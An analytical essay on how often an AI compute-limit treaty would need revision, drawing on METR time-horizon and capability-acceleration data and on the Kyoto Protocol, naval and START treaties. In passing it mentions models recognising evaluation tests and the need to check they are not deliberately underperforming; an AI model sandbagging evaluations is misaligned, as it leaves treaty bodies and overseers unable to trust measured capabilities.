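METR's enlarged set of tasks was adequate for about four months. On 8 May 2026, METR added a notice to its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because the best models were succeeding at nearly everything in the set. The set had 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, none longer than 30 hours. METR had timed people on only five of these, and researchers had estimated the times for the rest.

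Estimates of AI time horizons have a wide margin of error, but a treaty would need them to be precise. METR found that the choice of tasks can often shift a horizon by a factor of two in either direction, and that fitting a different but equally reasonable curve can lower recent estimates by up to 35%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Because the top of that interval is more than twelve times the bottom, a party with a tenfold tolerance could not have told from this estimate alone whether its limit was current or long overdue for revision.

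Estimates of how fast AI time horizons grow are more robust than estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis and included the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects all the tasks equally shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler could not test for the possible bias that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the slope.

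A deeper problem with k is that the formula treats every tenfold increase in time horizon as the same amount of progress, whether it starts from three minutes or three days. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, allowing difficulty to rise unevenly with task length. They found that difficulty hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises almost regularly with length, so the problem matters less for today's models, which are far past that point. However, the data don't extend beyond the longest tasks tested.

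Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, goes further and argues that none of the usual measures has units of equal size on its vertical axis. Lewis compares one of them to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not the same gain in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. If that is right, negotiators can't choose one value of k and apply it for decades, but they can choose one for the next few doublings, based on what those doublings would let a model do.

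### Rates that change between reviews

The formula works only if D stays constant until the new limit applies, and it has not. Suppose negotiators had assumed a doubling time of 196 days, accepted a fourfold tolerance and a three-month lag, and fixed reviews 301 days apart. If horizons had been doubling every 131 days, capability would have grown eightfold before each new limit took effect.

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a group that studies AI trends, fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the measures: METR's time horizon; the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score; and a measure of mathematical ability. The acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem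 in writing before they answer. These models improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models.

The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI points out that the other three mostly test coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers have trained hardest. Several different curves fitted almost equally well, so the researchers could not determine a growth rate. Lewis also doubts that the agreement between METR's measure and ECI confirms much, because a measurement flaw common to both could produce the same speed-up.

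Forecasters have had trouble keeping up too. On 14 January 2026 Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March the estimate for Opus 4.6 was already half that, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. METR published an update on 20 November with far longer tasks. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate horizons would grow tenfold in a year, so a one-year lag would use up a tenfold tolerance.

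Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, has recently been falling faster. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on its own computer code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is about seven times as fast.

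Dividing D by seven would be a mistake, because nobody knows how much ability a given drop in loss brings, and the break may have a mundane cause. gw, a user of the forum LessWrong, suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Mowshowitz cites, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Techkoll, in the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), writes that ECI and an index of METR's own stayed on trend when the loss did not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

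The evidence from METR's study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic is harder to set aside, because it comes from a measure of ability. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives the main result as a 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's own version of ECI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's broader estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably explains much of this but found no decisive proof. If time horizons sped up as much, their doubling time would fall from 131 days to about 65, and with a fourfold tolerance and a three-month lag, reviews could be at most 40 days apart.

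Other evidence suggests slower growth in practical work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures on the tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a similar weakness in METR's new tests, in which models had to design evaluations for METR's staff to use and the staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

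How far this should reassure a treaty's negotiators depends on the danger they have in mind. Breaking into a computer network resembles the tasks on which AI has improved fastest, because the intruder knows at once whether an attempt has worked. Running a research programme for months without supervision depends far more on judgement. A limit that guards against hacking should probably use a short doubling time, and one that guards against fully automated AI research might use a longer one, at least until models improve at judgement. Either way, the parties would have to re-estimate D at every review and schedule reviews more often if it had fallen.

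### How a treaty changes the growth it depends on

All these rates come from a period without a treaty. An agreement that worked would slow progress, so the formula would allow longer intervals between reviews. Under a cap on training compute, models would improve mainly through better methods. If that raised the doubling time from 131 days to 230, a fourfold tolerance and a one-year lag would allow reviews 96 days apart. At 131 days, no interval would be short enough. MIRI's proposal to restrict research into training methods would lengthen the doubling time further.

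Negotiators can't count on the cap to slow growth when they schedule the first review, because they won't yet know whether it works. They would do better to base the first interval on the growth rate from before the treaty and lengthen later ones once they have recorded a year or two of slower growth.

Slow growth can still mislead treaty reviewers. If gw is right about OpenAI, the company's loss curve showed no sudden change for years while unused research piled up. A treaty body that timed its reviews by that curve would have seen little reason to hurry in 2025, and its old limit would still have been in place when the curve broke in February 2026. Companies under a cap could keep improving their methods, so they would build up the same kind of backlog, and every model they published would make progress look slower than it was.

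Capability growth may be slow because of the limit, so slow growth doesn't prove that the limit is unnecessary. If capability has doubled only once in two years, a government that wants looser rules can argue that the danger was exaggerated. But if the limit did slow growth, relaxing it would bring back the old doubling time and the old review problem.

### Rules that outlast the growth

The tables above apply to numerical limits, and other parts of an agreement go out of date at very different speeds. A ban on releasing any model that can break into most of a set of simulated networks still makes sense as models improve, as does the rule that only a person may decide to launch nuclear weapons. The ban will cover more models over time, and the simulated networks may need replacing as real networks change.

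Progress sometimes makes a limit too strict. If software companies used AI to repair most of the weaknesses in their products, a model with a given level of hacking skill would do less harm than before, and the parties could reasonably allow it. Whether a limit is out of date depends on how the abilities of models under the limit compare with what the world can withstand, not just on how much capability has grown.

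| Part of the agreement | What makes it out of date | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on training compute | Better training methods | Within one or two years, on the threefold estimate |
| Limit on unmonitored chips | Better training methods, which let fewer chips do the same work | About as fast as the compute limit |
| Notice period for withdrawal | Faster construction of data centres | Unknown, probably over several years |
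| Test that triggers a meeting | Models that score near the maximum, or that recognise the test | Possibly months, as with METR's tasks |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Nothing in AI progress itself | Decades |

Governments could give each part of a treaty its own review interval, such as five years for permanent duties and a few months for a compute limit. A single interval for the whole treaty would either be too long for the numerical limits or reopen the duties far more often than necessary.

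### Reviews timed by measured progress

If D keeps changing, the parties could drop the calendar and begin a review when capability has grown by a set multiple since the last one. Call that multiple g. Capability keeps growing during the lag, by 2^(L/D), so the parties have to begin early enough that

g × 2^(L/D) ≤ k

For a tenfold tolerance, a three-month lag and a doubling time of 131 days, g is about 6.2, so the review starts when capability has grown 6.2-fold. By the time the new limit applies, growth has reached tenfold. On a steady trend, a review scheduled after 344 days would start at the same time.

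The two methods give different results when the trend changes. Suppose horizons begin to double every 65 days just after a review. With the fixed date, capability grows about 100-fold before the new limit applies. With the progress rule, the review begins much sooner, and capability grows about 16-fold. This still exceeds the parties' tolerance, because capability grows faster during the lag than they assumed, but the excess is much smaller than with the fixed date.

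AI companies are already discussing limits of this kind for themselves. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes pretraining loss as a measure that developers could share and that could inform safety standards. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains how this would work. Companies would agree on common limits based partly on loss, and each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. The scheme sets no dates, so companies would have to wait longer if safety research was slow.

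Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, is open to the idea but sees drawbacks in using loss as the measure. Loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, so companies at the limit would put more effort into that stage, which Lorica notes has its own alignment problems. They could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train. Mowshowitz adds that companies use different data and split text into different units, so their losses are hard to compare. A treaty could allow for this by measuring each company's progress against its own earlier models, but a government would then have to trust that a rival's company had kept using the same test.

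Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold based on the pace of progress. It is met if capabilities advance, or Anthropic expects them to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if automated research is a plausible cause. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from the same policy and METR's study that the company has probably crossed it already. They disagree about timing despite using the same definition, and in a treaty the party being measured would have a strong incentive to favour the later date.

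A noisy measure could also trigger reviews at random. With an uncertainty of a factor of two in either direction, a single new model could appear to show 6.2-fold growth when the real growth was threefold. The parties could reduce this problem by using the trend across several models, though that would add a few months' delay. They would also need a deadline for a review in case the measure stopped working, as METR's did in May. For a compute threshold and a three-month lag, one year would be a reasonable deadline, since it matches a fourfold tolerance at threefold annual progress.

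### What would settle k and D

Most published measurements track the best models that companies release. Treaty reviewers need to know what developers can build at the treaty's compute limit, and how close that is to being dangerous. A technical body could measure both by testing models trained within the limit. Every three months, it would obtain the strongest model that anyone could train with exactly the permitted compute, including the compute for reinforcement learning. It would then test the model for the abilities the treaty aims to prevent, using the same tests and the same generous budget for running the model each time.

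Suppose that in the first round the model can complete hacking tasks that take an expert three hours, and security agencies judge that 30 hours would be dangerous, so k is 10. Three months later, the best model at the limit manages four hours. That is growth of one third in 91 days, or a doubling time of 219 days. With a three-month lag, the parties could wait 637 days from the first test before starting a revision. If the best model managed six hours in the next round, they would recalculate and set an earlier date.

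Estimating k would still involve judgement, because agencies would disagree about whether the dangerous level is 15 hours or 30. But they would be arguing about a particular ability and its consequences, which they can test in exercises, rather than about an abstract multiple. Halving k also shortens the interval by only one doubling time, 219 days in this example, and a party worried about the lower figure could ask for the shorter interval.

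The body would need to test models on tasks several weeks long, time people on all of them, and check that models were not deliberately underperforming. It would also have to pay for training at the limit. METR notes that developers may have to spend millions of dollars on compute to find out whether a new pretraining method works at full scale. An international agency could afford this, and a wrong limit would cost far more.

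Access would be harder to obtain. The body would need each company's best training methods, which are its most valuable secrets, and a government might refuse to let a rival's officials see them. Anthropic invited METR in, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A treaty could let inspectors work inside the company and publish only the resulting values of k and D, if the other parties would accept figures they could not check.

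## Whether governments can revise a treaty in time

The formula for review intervals treats the revision lag as known, but governments seldom know how long a revision will take when they start one. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that set binding emission limits for developed countries, is a useful test because its negotiators planned the revision in advance. They gave the limits an end date and required governments to start considering new ones seven years before that date. Governments started on time, but the new limits took fifteen years to become law, taking effect on the last day of the period they covered.

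### Limits with an end date

The Protocol doesn't expire. It belongs to a larger treaty, the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), and one secretariat serves both. Only the emission limits were temporary. A table called Annex B set each developed country's limit for 2008 to 2012 as a percentage of its emissions in a base year, usually 1990. The limit was 92% for most EU countries, 94% for Japan, 100% for Russia and 108% for Australia. A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and had a 92% limit could therefore emit up to 460 million tonnes over the five years and sell any allowance it didn't use.

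An AI agreement with an expiring compute threshold would resemble the Kyoto Protocol, except that Kyoto had no fallback. If governments did not agree on new limits by 31 December 2012, none would apply from the next day.

New limits required an amendment to Annex B. Each country had to consent in writing to its own limit, so others could not impose one. Three-quarters of all parties, counting the many developing countries that had no limits, then had to accept the amendment. It would take effect on the ninetieth day after the last of these acceptances, and only for the countries that had accepted it.

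The requirement to start talks seven years early contained a drafting mistake. UNFCCC's *Possible elements for amendments to the Kyoto Protocol* (2009), a note by the chair of the negotiations, points out that the sentence also required talks on the third and all later periods to begin by 2005. Negotiators drafted a correction in 2010, under which talks would start five or seven years before the end of each period, but left it out of the final amendment. A seven-year lead would also have been awkward with five-year periods, since talks on each new period would have had to start two years before the previous period began.

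### Seven years of negotiation

The Kyoto Protocol entered into force in February 2005, and its parties first met later that year in Montreal. Their first decision, listed in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2006), opened talks on later commitment periods. The working group they set up aimed to have an amendment ready for the Copenhagen conference in December 2009. It had none ready then or at the next two annual conferences. In Durban in 2011, governments agreed that a second commitment period would begin on 1 January 2013, but did not settle its length or its emission limits.

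Much of the difficulty concerned countries that had no limits. The United States had signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and China and India had no targets because the Protocol treated them as developing countries. Governments were also negotiating a worldwide agreement to begin in 2020, which became the Paris Agreement. In May 2012, Australia, speaking for a group that included Canada, Japan and Russia, insisted that all the major economies had to act.

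Abdul Aziz (2012), in *Doha must adopt 2nd commitment period under the Kyoto Protocol*, reported a dispute at the same meeting over how long the second commitment period should last. Nauru, speaking for the small island states, wanted five years. It argued that the limits on offer were already too weak to keep warming below 1.5 degrees, and that an eight-year period would lock them in. A major scientific assessment was due in 2014, and the cost of cutting emissions was falling, so governments would soon have good reasons to choose stricter limits. A shorter period would also show sooner which countries had failed to comply. The African countries and the least developed countries took the same side.

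The EU, Switzerland and Australia's group wanted the second period to last eight years. The EU's main reason was that the period would then end just as the worldwide agreement began. Australia later added that several governments had built their domestic policies around that length. Nauru pointed out that all the developed countries had acknowledged they could state five-year limits if asked. The EU accepted that eight years risked locking in weak limits, and it proposed a review during the period and a simpler way for countries to tighten their own targets.

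Delegates also disagreed about leftover allowances. Some countries had emitted far less than their first limits allowed and wanted to keep the difference. Ukraine rejected any cancellation of what it called "legitimately acquired sovereign property", while most parties feared that countries would use the surplus to meet new limits without cutting emissions. Any agreement that sets a total for a fixed period has to settle what happens to the unused part each time a period ends.

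UNFCCC's *Outcome of the work of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (2012), a draft dated 6 December, still gave the end of the Kyoto Protocol's second commitment period as either 2017 or 2020. The parties adopted the Doha Amendment two days later, 24 days before that period began. It set limits for 2013 to 2020 that together would cut the participants' emissions to at least 18% below 1990 levels. The parties also promised small island states that countries would revisit their targets by 2014.

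### The legal gap

The secretariat had warned governments about the timing more than two years earlier. UNFCCC's *Legal considerations relating to a possible gap* (2010) calculates that 143 of the 190 parties would have to accept an amendment by 3 October 2012 for it to apply on time. The Doha conference opened almost two months later.

Without an amendment in force, developed countries would have no emission limits under the Protocol from 1 January 2013. Some duties, such as financial support for poorer countries, would continue because they did not depend on a commitment period. It was legally unclear whether other parts would continue, such as the registration of projects under the clean development mechanism, which let developed countries earn credits by paying for emission cuts in developing ones. Enforcement would also weaken, because a country that exceeded its first limit was supposed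 to lose part of its next allowance, and during a gap there would be no next allowance to reduce.

The secretariat described three ways to avoid the gap. One was a faster amendment rule, such as an opt-out rule, under which an amendment binds every party that doesn't object within a set time. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, goes further and lets a two-thirds majority adjust existing limits for everyone. But Kyoto's parties could adopt a faster rule only by amending the treaty under the slow one, so the change would come too late for 2013. It would also bind only the countries that accepted it, leaving the parties with two different amendment rules.

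Another option was to extend the first period by a year or two with the same limits, but this also required an amendment. The parties could announce an extension at their annual meeting without amending the treaty, but the secretariat considered that only a political promise.

The remaining choice was provisional application. Governments had often used it to bridge gaps between successive commodity agreements, including one on tropical timber in 1994. A country that agrees to apply an amendment provisionally is legally bound by it but can stop by giving notice that it doesn't intend to ratify. Some countries' laws may also prevent the government from applying a treaty before parliament approves it.

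At Doha, many developing countries wanted the amendment to make provisional application a legal duty. Chee (2012), in *Kyoto Protocol second commitment period still mired in differences*, quotes delegates who feared that the limits would otherwise be voluntary. Australia's group replied that some of its members could not apply the amendment provisionally. The EU promised to apply the new limits immediately, whatever happened with ratification.

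The draft of 6 December offered a choice between automatic provisional application for every country that didn't declare a legal obstacle, optional provisional application, and a general commitment to apply the new limits. According to UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2013), the parties chose the optional version. Countries that did not apply the amendment provisionally were to carry out their commitments consistently with their own laws. The parties also dropped a penalty for delay, under which a country would have lost the right to use certain carbon credits on 1 July 2014 unless it had ratified the amendment or was applying it provisionally.

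The voluntary arrangement seems to have worked. UNFCCC's *Ratification of Multilateral Climate Agreement Gives Boost to Delivering Agreed Climate Pledges* (2020) states that the countries with second-period limits had been applying the amendment provisionally, and that their emissions in 2018 were 25.3% below 1990 levels. They had promised a cut of 18%.

However, most of these countries had to do little to meet the limits. The EU's target for 2013 to 2020 was an average of 20% below its base level, and by 2012 its emissions had already fallen 19% since 1990. Kyoto therefore shows that governments will apply a limit before it is legally binding when they have nearly met it already. It is much weaker evidence that they would do so when the limit would force them to stop something they want to do.

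### The 2014 review of targets

Small island states lost the argument over the length of the commitment period and got a promise to revisit targets in return. Under the Doha decision, every country with an emissions limit would revisit it by 2014. Governments had to report their plans for further cuts by 30 April that year, and ministers would discuss the reports that summer. The aim was for developed countries to cut their combined emissions to at least 25 to 40% below 1990 levels by 2020.

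The Doha Amendment also created a quick procedure for tightening a limit. A country could propose a stricter target for itself, and the target would count as adopted unless more than three-quarters of the countries voting objected. It would become binding, without ratification, on 1 January of the year after the UN circulated it. But until the amendment entered into force, countries could use the procedure only by applying it provisionally.

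No country proposed a stricter target. Forty parties spoke at the ministers' meeting in Bonn on 5 June 2014, and UNFCCC's *High-level Ministerial Round Table on Increased Ambition of Kyoto Protocol Commitments* (2014) records that those with emission limits confirmed their existing ones. Some said they expected to emit less than their limits allowed. *Concerns over no 'revisit' of mitigation ambition by developed countries* (Chiew and Bose, 2014) reports that the EU expected its emissions for 2013 to 2020 to average 22.8% below the base level, almost three points better than its target. The EU could have tightened its target to match this forecast without cutting emissions more than it already expected to.

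The EU repeated its offer to cut emissions by 30% if other developed countries made comparable cuts and developing countries contributed adequately. Norway offered to go from 30% to 40% on similar terms. Stricter targets without conditions would have weakened these governments' position in the talks on the worldwide agreement, and China's minister complained in Bonn that countries were using their targets as a "bargaining chip".

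In December 2014, developing countries asked for a formal group to discuss how to get the promised increases. Developed countries objected that its purpose was unclear. The subject has stayed on the agenda ever since. UNFCCC's *Provisional agenda and annotations* (2025) notes that ten sessions in a row had ended without a conclusion on it. In November 2025 the parties postponed it again, almost five years after the targets had expired.

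### Eight years of ratification

By August 2014, twenty months after the Doha conference, 11 countries had accepted the Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol, which needed 144 acceptances to take effect. The EU and several of its members accepted it on 21 December 2017, five years into the amendment's eight-year commitment period. By early 2018, the total was 109.

Climate Home News' *Nigeria, Jamaica bring closure to the Kyoto Protocol era, in last-minute dash* (2020) describes how the head of the UN climate secretariat urged the remaining countries to hurry in the final weeks. Jamaica and then Nigeria brought the total to 144 ratifications by 2 October 2020. The emissions limits took effect 90 days later, on 31 December, and would have expired before taking effect if the last ratification had come a day later.

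After entry into force, the secretariat could issue the second period's emission allowances, and the Protocol's compliance committee could use its full powers over the new limits. Both came too late to influence emissions during the period. Climate Home News called the entry into force "mostly symbolic", though it also reported that analysts thought a failure to ratify would have damaged trust in the climate talks.

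Most of the countries that had not ratified by then were developing countries without limits, which had little reason to hurry because the amendment required nothing of them. The countries with limits were slow for other reasons. In June 2014 the EU planned to ratify in 2015, once governments had adopted detailed accounting rules, but it took two years longer. Switzerland attributed its delay to the time ratification takes in a direct democracy.

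### The countries that left

Canada gave notice of withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol on 15 December 2011, and it took effect a year later, one week after the Doha conference. Canada therefore left before the final assessment of whether countries had kept to their first-period limits, which was not due until 2015. Japan and Russia told the secretariat in December 2010 that they would take no second-period limits. They could do this while remaining parties to the Protocol because their first-period limits were about to end. New Zealand also stayed in without a second-period limit and made its pledge under the parent convention instead.

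The parties that accepted new limits for the Kyoto Protocol's second period were mainly the EU and its members, Australia, Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. In May 2012 the EU estimated that this period would cover at most 14% of the world's emissions. Worldwide emissions rose while the participants' emissions fell.

If the Doha Amendment had entered into force on 1 January 2013, emissions would probably have been much the same, because the same countries would have had the same limits. Those countries would have received their allowances sooner, and the compliance committee could have acted against any that exceeded its limit. Limits on Canada, Japan and Russia could have made a larger difference, because those countries had none under the treaty for eight years.

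The Kyoto Protocol's emission limits ended again after 2020. The parties' provisional agenda for 2021 included a third commitment period, but they never agreed on one, and the Paris Agreement had taken over by then. The Protocol remains in force and its parties still meet every year, but it no longer limits their emissions.

### What caused the delay

The end date, the ratification rule and the politics each account for a different part of this record. Changing a few rules while keeping everything else the same helps to separate their effects.

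| Change to the rules | When the second-period limits would have become binding | Effect on who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Only countries with limits have to ratify | March 2018 at the earliest, because of the EU | Probably none |
| An amendment binds every country that doesn't object within six months | June 2013 | Probably none, since an unwilling country could object |
| Every country must apply the amendment provisionally | 1 January 2013 | Some countries might have refused to take a limit |
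| The old limits continue until new ones replace them | December 2020, with the old limits binding until then | Japan and Russia would have had to withdraw to escape their limits |

The ratification rule caused most of the eight-year delay after Doha. An opt-out rule would have cut the delay to about six months, because the UN circulated the amendment on 21 December 2012. But no ratification rule could have shortened the seven years of talks before Doha, because there was no amendment to ratify yet.

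Because the limits had an end date, the slow negotiation left a legal gap. Without one, the 2012 limits would still have applied even if governments had taken until 2020 to agree. The end date also made it easier for Japan and Russia to give up their limits, because a government that lets a limit run out attracts less criticism than one that withdraws from a treaty, and it keeps its seat at the meetings. Canada withdrew anyway, which suggests that permanent limits would not have kept every reluctant country in.

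The talks were long and the limits weak for political reasons. Developed countries would not promise more without similar promises from the United States and China, and the Protocol gave them no way to get those promises. Better procedures would have shortened only the part of the delay that came after governments had agreed, though that was more than half of the fifteen years.

The drafters of an AI agreement would have to choose its amendment procedures at the start. By 2010, the parties to the Kyoto Protocol knew which rules would have prevented the gap between commitment periods, but they had to follow the existing amendment rule to change it, so they could not adopt a better one in time.

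### Which problems would recur between two AI powers

An agreement between the United States and China alone would avoid the long wait for 144 acceptances. Under MIRI's second draft, for example, the two governments could change the agreement by consensus in its council. But the original treaty would still need approval at home. In the United States, a treaty normally needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, and the Kyoto Protocol never reached a ratification vote there. The Protocol took effect without the United States, but a treaty between two countries would need both to join.

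Free-riding, which did Kyoto the most damage, would be less of a problem for a joint limit on AI training by the United States and China. When Japan dropped its emissions limits, the EU kept its own, and Japan still benefited from the EU's cuts. If China abandoned the AI limit, it would have to expect the United States to resume training too. The United States would face the same risk, so both governments would have a reason to stay that Japan did not.

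Governments revising an AI treaty would also demand comparable action from each other, though two governments might find this demand easier to satisfy. The EU's offer of a 30% cut depended on dozens of other countries, and the most important of them had no limits under the Protocol. The United States and China could each offer to tighten their limits if the other did, and both could act on the same day. The problem would return if developers in other countries began to catch up. At the Bonn meeting, some governments argued that their limits covered too small a share of world emissions to stop climate change, and the United States or China could make the same argument about a treaty that covered a shrinking share of advanced AI.

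Provisional application would be harder for a compute cap than it was for Kyoto's second round of emissions limits. European governments applied those limits early because they had almost met them. The cap would stop the largest American and Chinese companies from training models they were already planning, and either government could end provisional application by giving notice. Neither would accept the cap for long unless inspections also began provisionally, so that each could check that the other's companies were obeying it. The two governments would probably have to agree on the inspections before they signed.

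A legal gap would also do more harm under an AI treaty than under a climate treaty. A country that emits too much one year can emit less later to make up for it. If a company trains a dangerous model during a gap of a few months, the model still exists when the new limit takes effect, and others may have copied it. An old AI limit should therefore stay in force until a new one replaces it, but it would weaken in the meantime. With efficiency tripling every year, a limit that took eight years to enter into force, as Kyoto's second set did, would by then allow training runs with about 6,600 times the effective compute its drafters intended. Emissions limits don't weaken this way, because a tonne of carbon dioxide warmed the planet about as much in 2020 as it did in 2012.

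The climate talks' dispute over a five-year or eight-year period would probably return in a different form. Governments that had planned around a limit would want it to last, and people worried about rapid progress would want an early chance to tighten it. In those talks, the small island states could argue for the shorter period, and they won a review in return for accepting the longer one. Countries outside an American–Chinese council might be unable to argue their case or win a review.

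Such countries, or a government that wanted a shorter period, might be offered a review clause as a compromise. Kyoto's 2014 review in Bonn shows how little such a clause can achieve, because governments that wanted to keep their targets only had to say so. Kyoto's quick procedure for tightening targets didn't help either, because each country could use it only for its own limit. An AI power would be even less willing to lower its own limit while its rival's stayed the same. Automatic cuts agreed in advance would be more useful, because a government that wanted to keep the old limit would have to persuade its rival.

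## Whether an expiry date brings a new deal

Governments agreed on new Kyoto limits before the old ones expired, so supporters of sunset clauses could call that deadline a partial success. Arms treaties are a closer comparison for an AI agreement between the United States and China, because they also bind a few rival powers, any one of which can wreck the agreement.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

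The Washington Naval Treaty of 6 February 1922 limited the battleships of the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy. Its replacement schedule would eventually leave the Americans and British with fifteen battleships each and Japan with nine, a ratio of 5:5:3. With a few exceptions, the parties also agreed not to start building any battleships for ten years from November 1921.

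The smaller share was a good bargain for Japan, the weaker industrial power, which accepted it partly to save money. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* adds that Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, saw that the Americans would have to shrink their fleet too, which would make it less of a threat. According to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*, Isoroku Yamamoto, who later commanded Japan's main fleet, had seen American car factories and believed that the United States could outbuild Japan by far more than five to three.

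The treaty would end only if a party gave two years' notice. Article XXIII of the official text, which the British government published in 1924, kept it in force until 31 December 1936 and indefinitely after that without such notice. Notice from one party would end the treaty for all five, and they would have to hold a conference within a year of receiving it.

In 1930 the parties met in London and extended the pause in building, which would otherwise have ended in 1931. Article 1 of the new treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, barred the United States, Britain and Japan from starting replacement battleships before 1937. France and Italy could still build a few that they were already owed. Article 23, in a copy held by the National Library of New Zealand, required a conference in 1935 to write a successor treaty.

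Japan gave notice in late December 1934, just in time to end the Washington treaty on the earliest possible date. The parties met in London a year later, as they had promised. Japan demanded a fleet as large as the American and British ones and walked out when the others refused. The remaining powers except Italy signed a treaty in 1936 that was to last until the end of 1942, with consultations on its replacement due in late 1940. By then Britain was at war with Germany and Italy. The treaty was largely ineffective without Japan and Italy, and navies were again building battleships, larger than before.

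The same three naval powers extended their limits in 1930 and lost them six years later. In 1922 Japan's government thought the limits held back the United States, but by 1934 a more militarist government thought they held back Japan. The treaty would have continued by default, but Japan was willing to end it openly, which gave the other powers two years' warning.

### Fourteen months without inspections

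START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 December 2009. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed its successor, New START, the following April, but it did not take effect until 5 February 2011. For fourteen months, neither country had a treaty right to inspect the other's missile bases. Liang and Kimball (2026) explain in *New START on the Brink* that a 2002 agreement still limited each country to 2,200 deployed warheads but added no inspections.

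Both governments wanted the inspections back. In June 2010 General Kevin Chilton, who commanded America's nuclear forces, told Congress that without a new treaty the Russians would be unconstrained and the United States would have no insight into what they were doing. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official interviewed for the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026), says inspections also helped the Russians understand American forces. Michael Elliott, who represented the American military at the New START talks, adds that inspections save money, because commanders ask for extra weapons when analysts are less sure what a rival has.

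New START is the best evidence that a deadline can bring a new deal. It set a limit about 30% below the 2002 ceiling and let inspectors count the warheads on individual missiles. But Albertson (2026), in *Taking a Deep Breath after the New START Treaty Expires*, points out that the negotiations took almost a year even though both governments wanted a treaty, had START I as an agreed starting point and had worked together for years.

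The gap also gave leverage to the American politicians who were least concerned about it. Senators led by Jon Kyl demanded a long-term plan and budget for modernising nuclear weapons before they would consider ratification. In November 2010 the Obama administration offered revised spending estimates totalling $85 billion. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26 the next month, though Kyl still voted against it.

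### New START's only extension

New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. It also capped launchers and bombers, deployed or not, at 800, so neither side could keep a large reserve ready for a rapid build-up. Inspectors made eighteen visits a year, the two governments regularly exchanged data, and a joint commission met at least twice a year to settle disputes.

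The treaty ran for ten years, and the parties could extend it once, by up to five years. As the end of the first term approached, President Donald Trump's first administration tried to bring China into the talks. In late 2020 it offered Russia a short extension in return for new verification measures and a freeze on warheads, but Russia rejected the offer, according to *The Aftermath*, an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists. Joe Biden took office on 20 January 2021. On 3 February, two days before the treaty would have ended, he and Vladimir Putin agreed to extend it for the full five years.

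The deadline forced a quick decision, but it left a two-week-old administration no time to negotiate changes. The parties renewed the same limits for another five years, and the treaty still did not cover the subjects they had been arguing about, such as Russia's short-range weapons and China's growing arsenal.

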